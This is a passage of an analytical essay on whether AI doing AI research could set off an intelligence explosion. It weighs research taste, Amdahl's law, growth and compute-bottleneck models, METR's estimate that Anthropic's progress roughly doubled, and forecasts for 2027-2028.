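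The opposing view is that models may struggle to learn which research problems to choose, because reinforcement learning needs a very large number of scored attempts. If a computer can mark a coding answer in a minute, one machine can mark half a million of them in a year. A research direction that takes three months to test gives only four results a year, and each result also depends on who did the work, how much compute they had and luck. Anthropic also considers it possible that the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one will not come from more compute and data, in which case progress would need a new idea on the scale of the Transformer.

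Todd has two answers. The first is that checkability is a matter of degree, so the same methods work on slower tasks but take longer. This is fair, but the delay could be large, and an explosion is a claim about speed. The second is that training on checkable tasks also improves performance on less checkable ones. In *Absolute Zero*, practice on programs improved performance in mathematics by 15 points, but mathematics problems also have definite answers. The results from METR and OpenAI suggest that the transfer to real research is partial.

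A model can also get around the shortage of feedback by learning from the decades of research results that people have already published. Jiaxin Wen, Chenglei Si and colleagues did this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025). They collected pairs of ideas with the same aim from published papers, and trained a model on 6,000 pairs to predict which idea had done better on a benchmark. They tested it on 1,585 pairs published after the underlying model's training data ended, so the results couldn't have been in that data.

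The trained system was right 77% of the time, while strong models without this training did no better than guessing. On a smaller set about language technology, the system was right 64.4% of the time and human experts 48.9%, about the same as guessing. On unpublished ideas, including some that an AI had proposed, the system was right 63.6% of the time.

We can apply these figures to the laboratory from an earlier section, which has 50 proposals, 5 of which would work, and can test only 10. Choosing at random would find one working proposal on average. Suppose instead that a predictor scores every proposal, that the scores follow bell curves, and that, given a working proposal and a failing one, it scores the working one higher 64% of the time. Testing its top 10 would then find about 1.7 of the 5. At 77%, it would find about 2.6. A modest predictor could therefore save a laboratory a good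 deal of compute, although the person with good taste in that example found four.

The experiment is good evidence against the claim that judgement about research can't be learned from data. It also makes human taste look less mysterious, or at least less reliable, than the people who have it tend to think. But people had already proposed both ideas in every pair and chosen the benchmark used to compare them. The model learned to evaluate research directions, but not to come up with them or to notice when a benchmark was no longer worth improving on, which Chen, Wang and Qu treat as a separate job.

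*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) tries to measure the importance of research ideas by citations. It trained a judge model on about 700,000 pairs of papers, one highly cited and one rarely cited, then used the judge to reward another model for proposing ideas. Citations reflect what a field cares about, and Csikszentmihalyi argued that the field decides what counts as creative. But citations also reflect fashion and famous names, so a model trained heavily to maximize them will probably learn to propose ideas that resemble recent successful papers.

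Another drawback of published papers as training data is that they mostly leave out failures. AI companies have fuller records of their own work, because their agents run thousands of experiments and record every one, including dead ends that no person would have written up. Lim and colleagues' proposal to train on pairs of copied runs would use records of this kind. When an experiment can settle a choice within hours, such as which change to try next or when to give up on a method, there is enough feedback for training to work, and models will very likely get much better at making such choices. There is much less feedback on what a laboratory should do next year, because only a few organisations have ever faced that decision at the present scale, and none of them can see how a different choice would have turned out.

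Todd thinks a better learning algorithm could shorten the wait. A model that learned as much from ten examples as a person does could pick up taste from the few examples there are. He argues that finding such an algorithm is probably itself a checkable task, so AI might do it in as little as a year. He is right that a better algorithm would be easy to recognise, because you could train two models on the same small set of examples and see which learns more. But a good test doesn't guarantee that anyone will find something that passes it, as Prime Intellect saw when it allowed its agents only new ideas.

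## How much could progress speed up if people kept setting the problems?

Even if AI systems never learn to choose good research problems and people have to keep doing it, progress could get much faster as machines take over the rest of the work. How much faster depends on how long people take to choose problems and on whether extra machine work can make up for a shortage of human judgement.

### Amdahl's law

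Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and people spend 5 of them deciding what to study. If AI did the other 95 days of work 10 times as fast, that work would take 9.5 days. The whole project would then take 14.5 days, which is 6.9 times as fast. If AI did its part 100 times as fast, the project would take 5.95 days. As long as people still need their 5 days, the project can't be more than 20 times as fast.

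In general, if people do a share s of the work and AI does the rest k times as fast,

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

and this is always below 1/s. The formula is Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who applied the reasoning to computers with many processors.

| Human share s | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
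| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |

Here s is a share of the time the work took before AI sped it up. After the speedup, the human part takes up a much larger share, about a third (5 of 14.5 days). The figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published about their own research don't measure s, because they count tasks, tokens or the running time of agents.

The formula also assumes that people and machines take turns. If people choose the next project while the machines work on the current one, a laboratory with AI that is 10 times as fast can finish a project every 9.5 days, or 10.5 times as often as before. The maximum speedup is still 20 times, because each project still needs 5 days of human work. To raise that limit, the laboratory has to find more people with good judgement or have its people set broader problems that keep the machines busy for longer.

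### Perspiration and friction

Anthropic uses similar reasoning to answer the objection that choosing problems matters most. It quotes Edison's remark that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration, and says that AI is automating the perspiration. Even if Claude never acquires good research taste, Anthropic expects "compounding acceleration". People would spend most of their time setting directions, which makes up a single-digit percentage of the work, so each could steer far more research.

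By Edison's figures, a human share of 1% would limit the speed-up to 100-fold. A share of 9% would limit it to about 11-fold. Either would be an enormous change, but the gains would not compound. If people's part of each project stays at 5 of the original 100 days, the speed-up can approach 20-fold but not exceed it, however good the machines become. For the gains to compound, the human part has to keep shrinking, or machine work has to replace some of the human judgement. Anthropic discusses Amdahl's law in the same article, using its own bottleneck in human code review as an example.

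In *Lossy self-improvement*, published on Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI is already improving AI but predicts that friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential. His first reason is that agents are good at improving one number, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together. In post-training, he says, over 90% of the challenge is getting the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things.

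His second reason is that people can supervise only so many agents. A researcher gains a lot from running three or four, and some people can make use of 30 or 40, but hardly anyone could come up with 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks every day. Each additional agent also adds less because similar models tend to propose similar solutions. Finally, people will keep deciding who gets the compute, which Lambert considers a small but permanent source of friction.

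The point about supervision is convincing if a person has to write every task, but weaker if one vague request can produce hundreds, and OpenAI's agents already launch other agents. Lambert also recalls that AutoML, software that searched for good network designs and settings, caused excitement during his PhD but never changed his job. That is a reasonable warning about hype, but AutoML could search only the options people had defined, while today's agents write their own code.

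Lambert's point about making many ideas work together is harder for Anthropic to answer. It suggests that the perspiration involves a good deal of judgement, so the human share could be larger than it looks. Still, none of this friction is enough by itself to make progress linear. Research would have to get harder about as fast as the researchers got better. Lambert believes something like this, citing Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", by which each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one more difficult.

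### When the gains feed back

Amdahl's law takes the speed of the machines as given. In a self-improving system, each success makes the machines faster, but the remaining improvements get harder to find.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's study of software progress, illustrate these two opposing effects with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI, so after two months the same computers can run two such researchers. If the next doubling takes four papers, twice as many as the last, the pair again need two months and the pace of progress stays the same. Progress slows down if the doubling takes six papers, because the pair then need three months, and speeds up if it takes only three, because they need a month and a half.

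To put this in a formula, let A be the capability of AI and R the amount of research effort:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

The growth rate is the percentage by which A rises per year, and c is a constant. λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps and is usually below 1 because researchers get in one another's way. β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as AI gets better.

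If AI does all the research, and research effort rises in proportion to capability, we can replace R with A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises as A rises if λ is larger than β, or in other words if the returns parameter

r = λ/β

is above 1.

Now suppose that people still supply part of the effort, and that AI's work can partly replace theirs:

R = A^(1−s) × H^s

H is the amount of human effort, which stays fixed, and s is now the weight of the human contribution. If s is 10%, doubling the AI contribution raises total research effort by 87%. If s is 20%, it raises it by 74%. The condition for accelerating growth becomes

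r × (1 − s) > 1

With r = 1.2, a human weight of 10% passes the test, at 1.08, and a weight of 20% fails it, at 0.96.

To see what this means in years, suppose λ = 1 and β = 5/6, which gives r = 1.2, and the first doubling of capability takes six months. These numbers are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Human weight s | r × (1 − s) | Tenth doubling takes | All ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|
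| 0 | 1.2 | 2.1 months | 3.1 years |
| 10% | 1.08 | 4.0 months | 4.1 years |
| 20% | 0.96 | 7.4 months | 5.6 years |

Progress accelerates with a human weight of 10% and slows down with 20%, but the two cases reach ten doublings of capability, an increase of about 1,000 times, only a year and a half apart. Anyone watching the first few doublings would struggle to distinguish them. Close to the threshold, the initial speed of progress matters more than whether it then accelerates or slows down. The weight could also fall if AI gradually took over more of the human part, and progress that started out slowing down could then begin to accelerate.

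This version of the formula favors AI, because it assumes that enough AI work can make up for any shortage of human effort. If people are indispensable, Amdahl's law applies instead, and research effort has a ceiling. Growth must then eventually slow as improvements get harder to find.

Progress could still be very fast at first. Suppose that people keep 5% of the work and AI does the rest almost instantly, so research goes 20 times as fast. The first doubling of capability then takes 9 days instead of six months. With the same λ and β, each doubling takes 1.78 times as long as the one before. Capability rises 32-fold in about six and a half months, but the sixth doubling takes over five months. Later doublings take longer than they did before AI helped, unless people's contribution grows too. This would count as an intelligence explosion for Chan and colleagues, who require only years of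 advances in a matter of months, but not under a definition that requires each gain to make the next come faster.

The right formula depends on what the people are doing. The laboratory in an earlier example had 50 proposals and enough compute to test 10 of them, so someone with good taste was very valuable. If each experiment needed a fifth of the compute, the laboratory could test all 50 and find every one that worked without any taste. Machine work can therefore replace human judgement when the job is to choose from a list. But if everyone is improving a benchmark that no longer matters, running more experiments on it won't reveal the mistake, and people may be indispensable until AI can notice such mistakes.

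### How large is r?

Eth and Davidson define r as the number of times AI software doubles in performance each time the cumulative research on it doubles. They relied largely on work by Epoch AI, which measured research effort by the number of researchers in a field. Epoch's central estimate of r for image recognition was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its other estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.6 for how efficiently reinforcement learning uses data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

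These figures mostly cover efficiency, meaning how little computing a program needs to do the same job. Eth and Davidson raised their estimate to between 1 and 4 to allow for new capabilities and for improvements made after a model's main training. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, assuming a fixed amount of hardware, because past researchers had more computing power every year.

That range has 1 near its middle, so we can't tell from it whether even full automation would lead to acceleration. The largest human weight that still allows acceleration is 1 − 1/r. This is 29% if r is 1.4 and 50% if r is 2, but if r is 0.9, even removing people would not be enough. Whether r is 0.8 or 1.8 matters more than whether people keep 5% or 15% of the work.

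r can't stay above 1 forever either. There must be some limit to what software can do on a given set of computers, and r falls to zero as AI approaches this limit. Eth and Davidson see no reason why the first AI systems that can do all of AI research should be close to this limit.

### Thorstad's pond

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks growth would slow long before that. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold, and chips kept improving at the old rate only because companies put far more labour and money into them. Thorstad says that AIs doing research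 would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems and not from who works on them.

Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find, but the growth model already allows for this. β is the rate at which they get harder to find, and an explosion requires only that research effort grow faster than that. Thorstad acknowledges that many arguments for the singularity already include diminishing returns.

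His semiconductor example can even support the opposite view. If productivity fell eighteen-fold while progress kept its pace, research effort must have risen about eighteen-fold, or just over four doublings. In those 43 years, at one doubling every two years, chip capacity doubled about 21 times. Each doubling of effort therefore produced roughly five doublings of output, so r was about 5. Eth and Davidson give a similar figure for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. Ideas got harder to find, but not nearly fast enough to stop an explosion if the chips had been doing the research.

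Thorstad argues more convincingly that intelligence may not grow in step with whatever is doubling. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold in fifty years, and few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains. If research ability behaves like this, R rises more slowly than A and the condition for an explosion gets stricter.

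Research effort can grow without any increase in intelligence. If AI becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many copies of the same AI researcher on the same computers. Ten copies will achieve less than ten times as much as one, but λ accounts for that. The argument that people still formulate AI's problems therefore works better against Good's ultraintelligent machine than against the idea that research will get vastly faster.

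Thorstad also insists that growth must stay fast for an intelligence explosion to occur. He recalls a 1960 model, fitted to past population growth, which predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026. The past estimates of r are similarly poor evidence about what happens after AI has improved another thousandfold, because they describe what human researchers achieved with much weaker software. People who predict growth over many orders of magnitude need better evidence than this. Five or ten doublings would still matter enormously, and predicting them requires less evidence.

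### Compute can be a bottleneck too

Compute, like people, is an input that might stay fixed, and researchers need it to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well extra thinking can replace compute.

Their measure is the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, a laboratory that is short of compute can make up for it with more thought, for example by designing small experiments that tell it as much as large ones. If σ is below 1, research effort hits a ceiling, as it does when people are indispensable. In the case in between, where σ is exactly 1, the condition for an explosion has a familiar form:

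r × (1 − γ) > 1

γ (gamma) is the weight of compute, and it takes the place of the human weight s. If compute and human effort are both fixed, the two weights add up. With 45% for compute and 10% for people, r would have to be above 2.2. The right figure to compare this with is Eth and Davidson's range of 1 to 4, because the lower range already allows for fixed hardware. (Multiplying 1 to 4 by 0.55 gives 0.55 to 2.2, very close to the range of 0.5 to 2 that they reached by judgement.)

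Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies shifted their spending towards it strongly enough to give a σ of 2.58. By this estimate, thought and compute replace each other easily, and an explosion is possible.

But the largest models also grew, so experiments near their size became more expensive even as each calculation got cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments of that size instead of raw compute, they estimated σ at −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking achieves nothing unless the number of large experiments also rises.

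They don't say which version is right, and it can't be determined from their data. They had only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. They also assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, which is one of the quantities they wanted to study. The optimistic result isn't secure either, because it fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently.

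In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson asks how much faster software would improve if a laboratory had unlimited AI researchers but no additional compute. Economists' estimates for other industries imply a ceiling between 2 and 100 times today's speed. Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible, because researchers with unlimited time could run smaller experiments, catch mistakes before starting, and stop each test as soon as the result was clear.

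Davidson's best evidence is that progress did not slow over the last ten years, even though people could run fewer and fewer experiments near the size of the largest models. The number fell because training runs grew faster than the world's supply of compute. If progress depended on such experiments, it should have slowed. Davidson puts the chance of an explosion despite the compute bottleneck at 10% to 40%. He defines an explosion as a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute in under a year, without new chips. Effective compute counts better software as if it were extra hardware.

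Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a model in which investment in compute drives progress in algorithms, so software alone can't set off an explosion. That is a defensible way to forecast the next few years, but it can't count as evidence against such an explosion, because the model assumes one can't happen.

The time it takes to train each new model also limits how much progress could speed up. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of every efficiency gain to shorten training. A 30-fold gain, for example, could cut training time to a third and leave a tenfold gain for improving the model.

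### From faster researchers to faster progress

Progress depends on compute as well as labour, so making researchers ten times as fast does not make progress ten times as fast. Redwood Research reads Anthropic as estimating that researchers would have to work about 40 times as fast to double the pace of progress. Redwood's own estimate is about 5 times as fast.

Redwood Research's calculation starts from a guess about how labour and compute combine:

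speed of research = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If people work four times as fast and compute stays the same, research goes 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast. Redwood also guesses that only two-thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms, and that the rest comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect. So overall progress goes

2/3 × 2.1 + 1/3 ≈ 1.7

times as fast. To double it, people would have to work 5.3 times as fast.

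The exponent is the weakest part of this calculation. Redwood considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour. The speed-up needed is 21 times at 0.3 and 3.7 times at 0.7. Anthropic's figure of 40 would require an exponent of about 0.25, which is outside Redwood's range but not absurdly far from it. The two organisations may also mean different things by productivity. Redwood asks how much faster employees would have to do everything, including thinking and attending meetings, to be as useful without AI as they now are with it. Anthropic's survey of its staff may have measured something vaguer.

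Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, falls between the two. She estimates that doubling the pace of progress initially requires labour to be four to nine times as fast. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. For Anthropic, whose progress METR found had roughly doubled, Cotra guesses, with great uncertainty, that labour now has to be about 10 times as fast. She compares this to researchers working in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less.

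We can now combine this with Amdahl's law. If people keep 5% of the work, research labour can go at most 20 times as fast. By Redwood's formula, overall progress would then go at most

2/3 × 20^0.55 + 1/3 ≈ 3.8

times as fast. With exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 the answers are 2.0 and 5.8. So if people went on setting the problems and could not be replaced at it, a year's worth of progress might take two to six months, at least until the easier ideas ran out. This rests on several guesses, but it is a far smaller number than the 20 in Amdahl's law, and compute accounts for most of the difference.

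### Kaplan on algorithms and compute

Redwood's guess that algorithms account for two-thirds of progress may be too low. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that progress in algorithms has dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, which is less than outsiders had typically estimated.

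The total includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. But "most" means that the largest models could have used more, and the statement covers only released models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) points out that Kaplan's charts also include three unreleased models, the latest of which scores well above Anthropic's best released model.

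Kaplan's account makes human researchers, and whatever speeds them up, more important. If algorithms accounted for 90% of progress instead of two-thirds, then by Redwood's formula people would have to work only 3.9 times as fast to double the rate of progress. With a human share of 5%, the maximum speedup would rise from 3.8 to 4.8 times. Kaplan's account also makes Anthropic's own much higher estimate harder to defend.

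Outside estimates agree that software is improving quickly. Epoch AI's *a rosetta stone for ai benchmarks* finds that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of the methods and data published between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Gathering and filtering text depends more on hard work than on inspiration, so this result supports Anthropic's claim that AI can advance without many brilliant ideas. But the two gains multiply to only about 44-fold in six years, far less than Epoch's rate would give. The rest may come from later stages of training, which Patel and Han left out, or from improvements that help only large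 models.

Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is consistent with his account of algorithms, because a company can use little compute to train the final model and a great deal on the experiments needed to work out how to train it. Compute is therefore still a bottleneck under his figures, though perhaps a weaker one. Whitfill and Wu got their pessimistic result because the largest training runs kept growing, so experiments near that size needed more and more compute. If a laboratory can build more capable models without making its training runs much larger, it can run more such experiments every time it buys more chips.

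## Is AI already speeding up AI research, and would that lead to an explosion?

AI is probably speeding up AI research already. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, while people still chose the direction of the research. An explosion would depend on the pace continuing to rise after this increase, and people who accept METR's estimate disagree about whether it will.

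### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Until then, most information about the technology had come from the AI companies themselves, as Chan and Huamani pointed out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

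Much of the evidence that METR could publish comes from a capability index. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines the results of many benchmarks into one score for each model. It relies on item response theory, a method that designers of school exams also use. In its simplest form,

expected score on a benchmark = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply scores rise with capability. This is the spam filter's curve again. A computer looks for the values of C and D that best fit all the known results, so two models can be compared even if they took different tests.

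Suppose a is 0.1 and a benchmark has a difficulty of 140. A model with a capability of 140 scores 50%, one at 160 scores 88%, and one at 180 scores 98%. Above that, scores barely differ between models, and the index has to rely on harder benchmarks. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly reaching this point.

Anthropic has its own version of the index, the AECI. According to an online summary titled *Epoch AI*, it draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores are not comparable with Epoch's public ones. METR found that AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

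The true uncertainty is wider than the interval, which covers only the uncertainty in each model's score (Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The index also has no natural unit, which is similar to a problem in Chalmers's argument. If the hardest benchmarks are further apart in difficulty than METR assumed, recent models have improved more than the index suggests.

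The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. This judgement rests partly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its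 compute between safety and capabilities.

### How much of it was AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed substantially in late 2025.

This guess is harder to check than the estimate of speed because, according to Cotra, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. The public evidence is mostly what employees said, and they disagreed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, the average staff estimate was that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

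*nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers another explanation. In 2024, OpenAI began to train models to reason at length before they answer, and its scores on the public index started to rise about twice as fast. Epoch AI estimates that the best scores have since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that do not reason this way. Nobody credited AI agents with that change, because they weren't good enough at the time. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Each company's rate of improvement has therefore doubled once, and Anthropic's doubling may come from the same improvement in training, a year later.

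This fits METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. It fits less well with METR's belief that AI is the main reason progress is still fast a year later, but most of the evidence that could settle the question is redacted.

Karthik Tadepalli raises a different doubt in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026). METR ruled out growth in the compute used for training, but researchers also need compute for experiments, and a company whose researchers have sped up has a strong incentive to buy them more. Tadepalli uses Redwood Research's formula from the last section. If labour and experimental compute both rise fourfold, research goes 4 times as fast, but if only labour does, research goes 2.1 times as fast. After accounting for the extra experimental compute, he estimates that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50%.

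Whether progress comes from AI's own work or from added compute matters a great deal for an explosion, because AI can't supply a company with four times as many chips every few months. The distinction matters even if AI deserves some credit for compute that the company bought because of AI.

### What the doubling does to the objection

METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks because those are what benchmarks contain. A benchmark can test whether a model fixed a bug, but not whether that bug was the right one to work on. The index could therefore rise for years without the models getting any better at choosing research problems.

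This limit applies to what METR measured in the finished models. Those models came from ordinary company research, in which people still decided what to study. So progress sped up while people set the direction, which counts against any version of the objection in which human direction prevents acceleration.

Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research does not show that AI can set the direction of that research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". AI-designed evaluations also received only a borderline grade in the tests of judgement that Kinniment and colleagues published two weeks later.

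The doubling also gives a rough upper limit on how much of the work people still do themselves. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-times speed-up from AI alone (about 2 to the power 0.8). By Redwood's formula, that speed-up requires research labour to be 3.7 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, the work that AI has not sped up can then have taken up at most 1/3.7, or 27%, of researchers' time before AI. If Cotra is right that labour is about 10 times as fast, the limit is 10%.

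METR's estimate is much weaker evidence about how far the acceleration can go, because it is compatible with people still doing 20% of the work or only 5%. At 20%, labour can't go more than 5 times as fast, and by the same formula overall progress can't go more than about 1.9 times as fast, so Anthropic would be close to its ceiling. At 5%, the ceiling on overall progress is 3.8 times.

### Davidson's three stages

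People draw two conclusions from METR's work: that AI will soon do all of AI research, and that progress will then keep accelerating until AI is far more capable than people. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson updates strongly towards the first and moderately towards the second.

His reasons for the first are that AI is already much better at research than he had thought and that it is improving faster.

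An explosion needs more than that, because the loop has to stay strong enough to accelerate with a fixed amount of compute. Davidson breaks the loop into three stages:

1. More capable AI does more research work.
2. More research work adds up to more total research effort.
3. More research effort produces more capable AI.

He thinks the first stage is much stronger than he used to believe, because a moderate rise in the index coincided with a big rise in the useful work AI did.

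Compute could limit progress in the second stage. Some economists hold that if labour speeds up and compute does not, progress will hardly speed up at all. Davidson says that a doubling from labour rules out this strong view. Compute may still become a bottleneck later, which he always considered more plausible. Some algorithms also help only in large models, so researchers might stop finding them if training runs stopped growing. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR foresaw "no obvious bottlenecks" for the next year.

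Davidson's argument assumes that the growth of compute did not accelerate. If Tadepalli is right and Anthropic also gave its researchers much more compute for experiments, the doubling did not come from labour alone, and the strong view could still be correct. Settling this requires knowing how much compute Anthropic used for experiments each month, which outsiders don't know.

On the third stage, Davidson notes that some of the recent progress came from a period when improvements were easier to find, as with reinforcement learning. He takes this as slight evidence that research effort produces more progress than he had thought. He says anyone who doubts that AI caused the speed-up should revise their view of this stage more, because something else must explain the faster progress. But if Anthropic just reached such a period a year after OpenAI, its speed-up is little evidence of how fast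 progress will be once the period ends.

A single doubling would also appear at the start of either an explosion or a one-off speed-up, as in the two series in the first section. Nobody can tell which it is until the next round of progress.

Davidson concludes that whether full automation would lead to an explosion "could go either way". He expects it to make progress two to three times as fast even without further acceleration, and thinks society could not cope with that pace either.

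### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, went much further. They forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive, which roughly means that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI. In August 2026, the most bullish of them gave this a 50% chance before 2029. After METR's assessment, all of them thought it would probably happen in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

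They reached these dates in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 | Automation brings no further acceleration |
| Extend Anthropic's ratings of how far AI has taken over each task | Late 2027 | The last tasks follow the same trend |
| Extend the productivity gain from each point on the index | July or December 2027 | The gain per point keeps growing at the same rate |
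| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 | The reports are accurate |
| Run their full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 | The model itself is sound |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all depend on data from one company and some also depend on the same METR estimate.

February 2027 is the least secure of these dates. Even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up this large by November 2026, so keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate means relying on a small and unusual set. Such a low probability may also mean that the model is wrong, and they consider how it might be. When they also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the forecasts moved later. In a typical run that matched, AI already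 had the research taste of a median researcher, the skill in dispute, by September 2026.

Extrapolating Anthropic's ratings has a related weakness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, relays a similar estimate by Benjamin Todd, who expects Claude to lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly to do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Claude presumably first took over the tasks that suited it best. If the last few per cent of the work consists of deciding what to study, the earlier trend is a poor guide to how long that will take.

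A company without AI would lose almost all of its code and most of its experiments, so it might prefer to keep only the AI long before AI chose problems as well as the best people do. Even if Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, AI might therefore meet the definition of a superhuman AI researcher while still being worse than people at formulating problems.

Their forecasting record is mixed. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in their scenario, and later revised this to 75%. But they now put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the scenario. Their dates have moved both earlier and later, and a forecast that moves by more than a year after one report could easily move back.

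Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research was also surprised. He had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. In April, Redwood considered it very unlikely that AI was making Anthropic's employees four times as fast at everything. By Redwood's formula, METR's estimate implies a speed-up of almost that size by October.

Other forecasts allow a little more time. In May, before METR's assessment, Jack Clark gave at least a 60% chance that a model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. A target is weaker evidence than a forecast, though OpenAI did announce its "research intern" on schedule in September 2026.

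The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are among the best-known sceptics, argue that AI is a "normal technology" like electricity. They expect it to change the world over decades, because organisations have to rebuild their work around it and because high benchmark scores often don't carry over to real jobs. The need to reorganise hardly applies inside an AI company, which can start using a new model on the day it finishes training. The problem with benchmarks applies fully to METR's estimate, which rests largely on them. Their view is compatible with AI research moving much faster than the rest of the economy.

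### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra explains that the company meets it when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the automation of research is a plausible cause.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports, however, that the private version, which METR saw, gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a figure above 2 as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the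 early-warning threshold.

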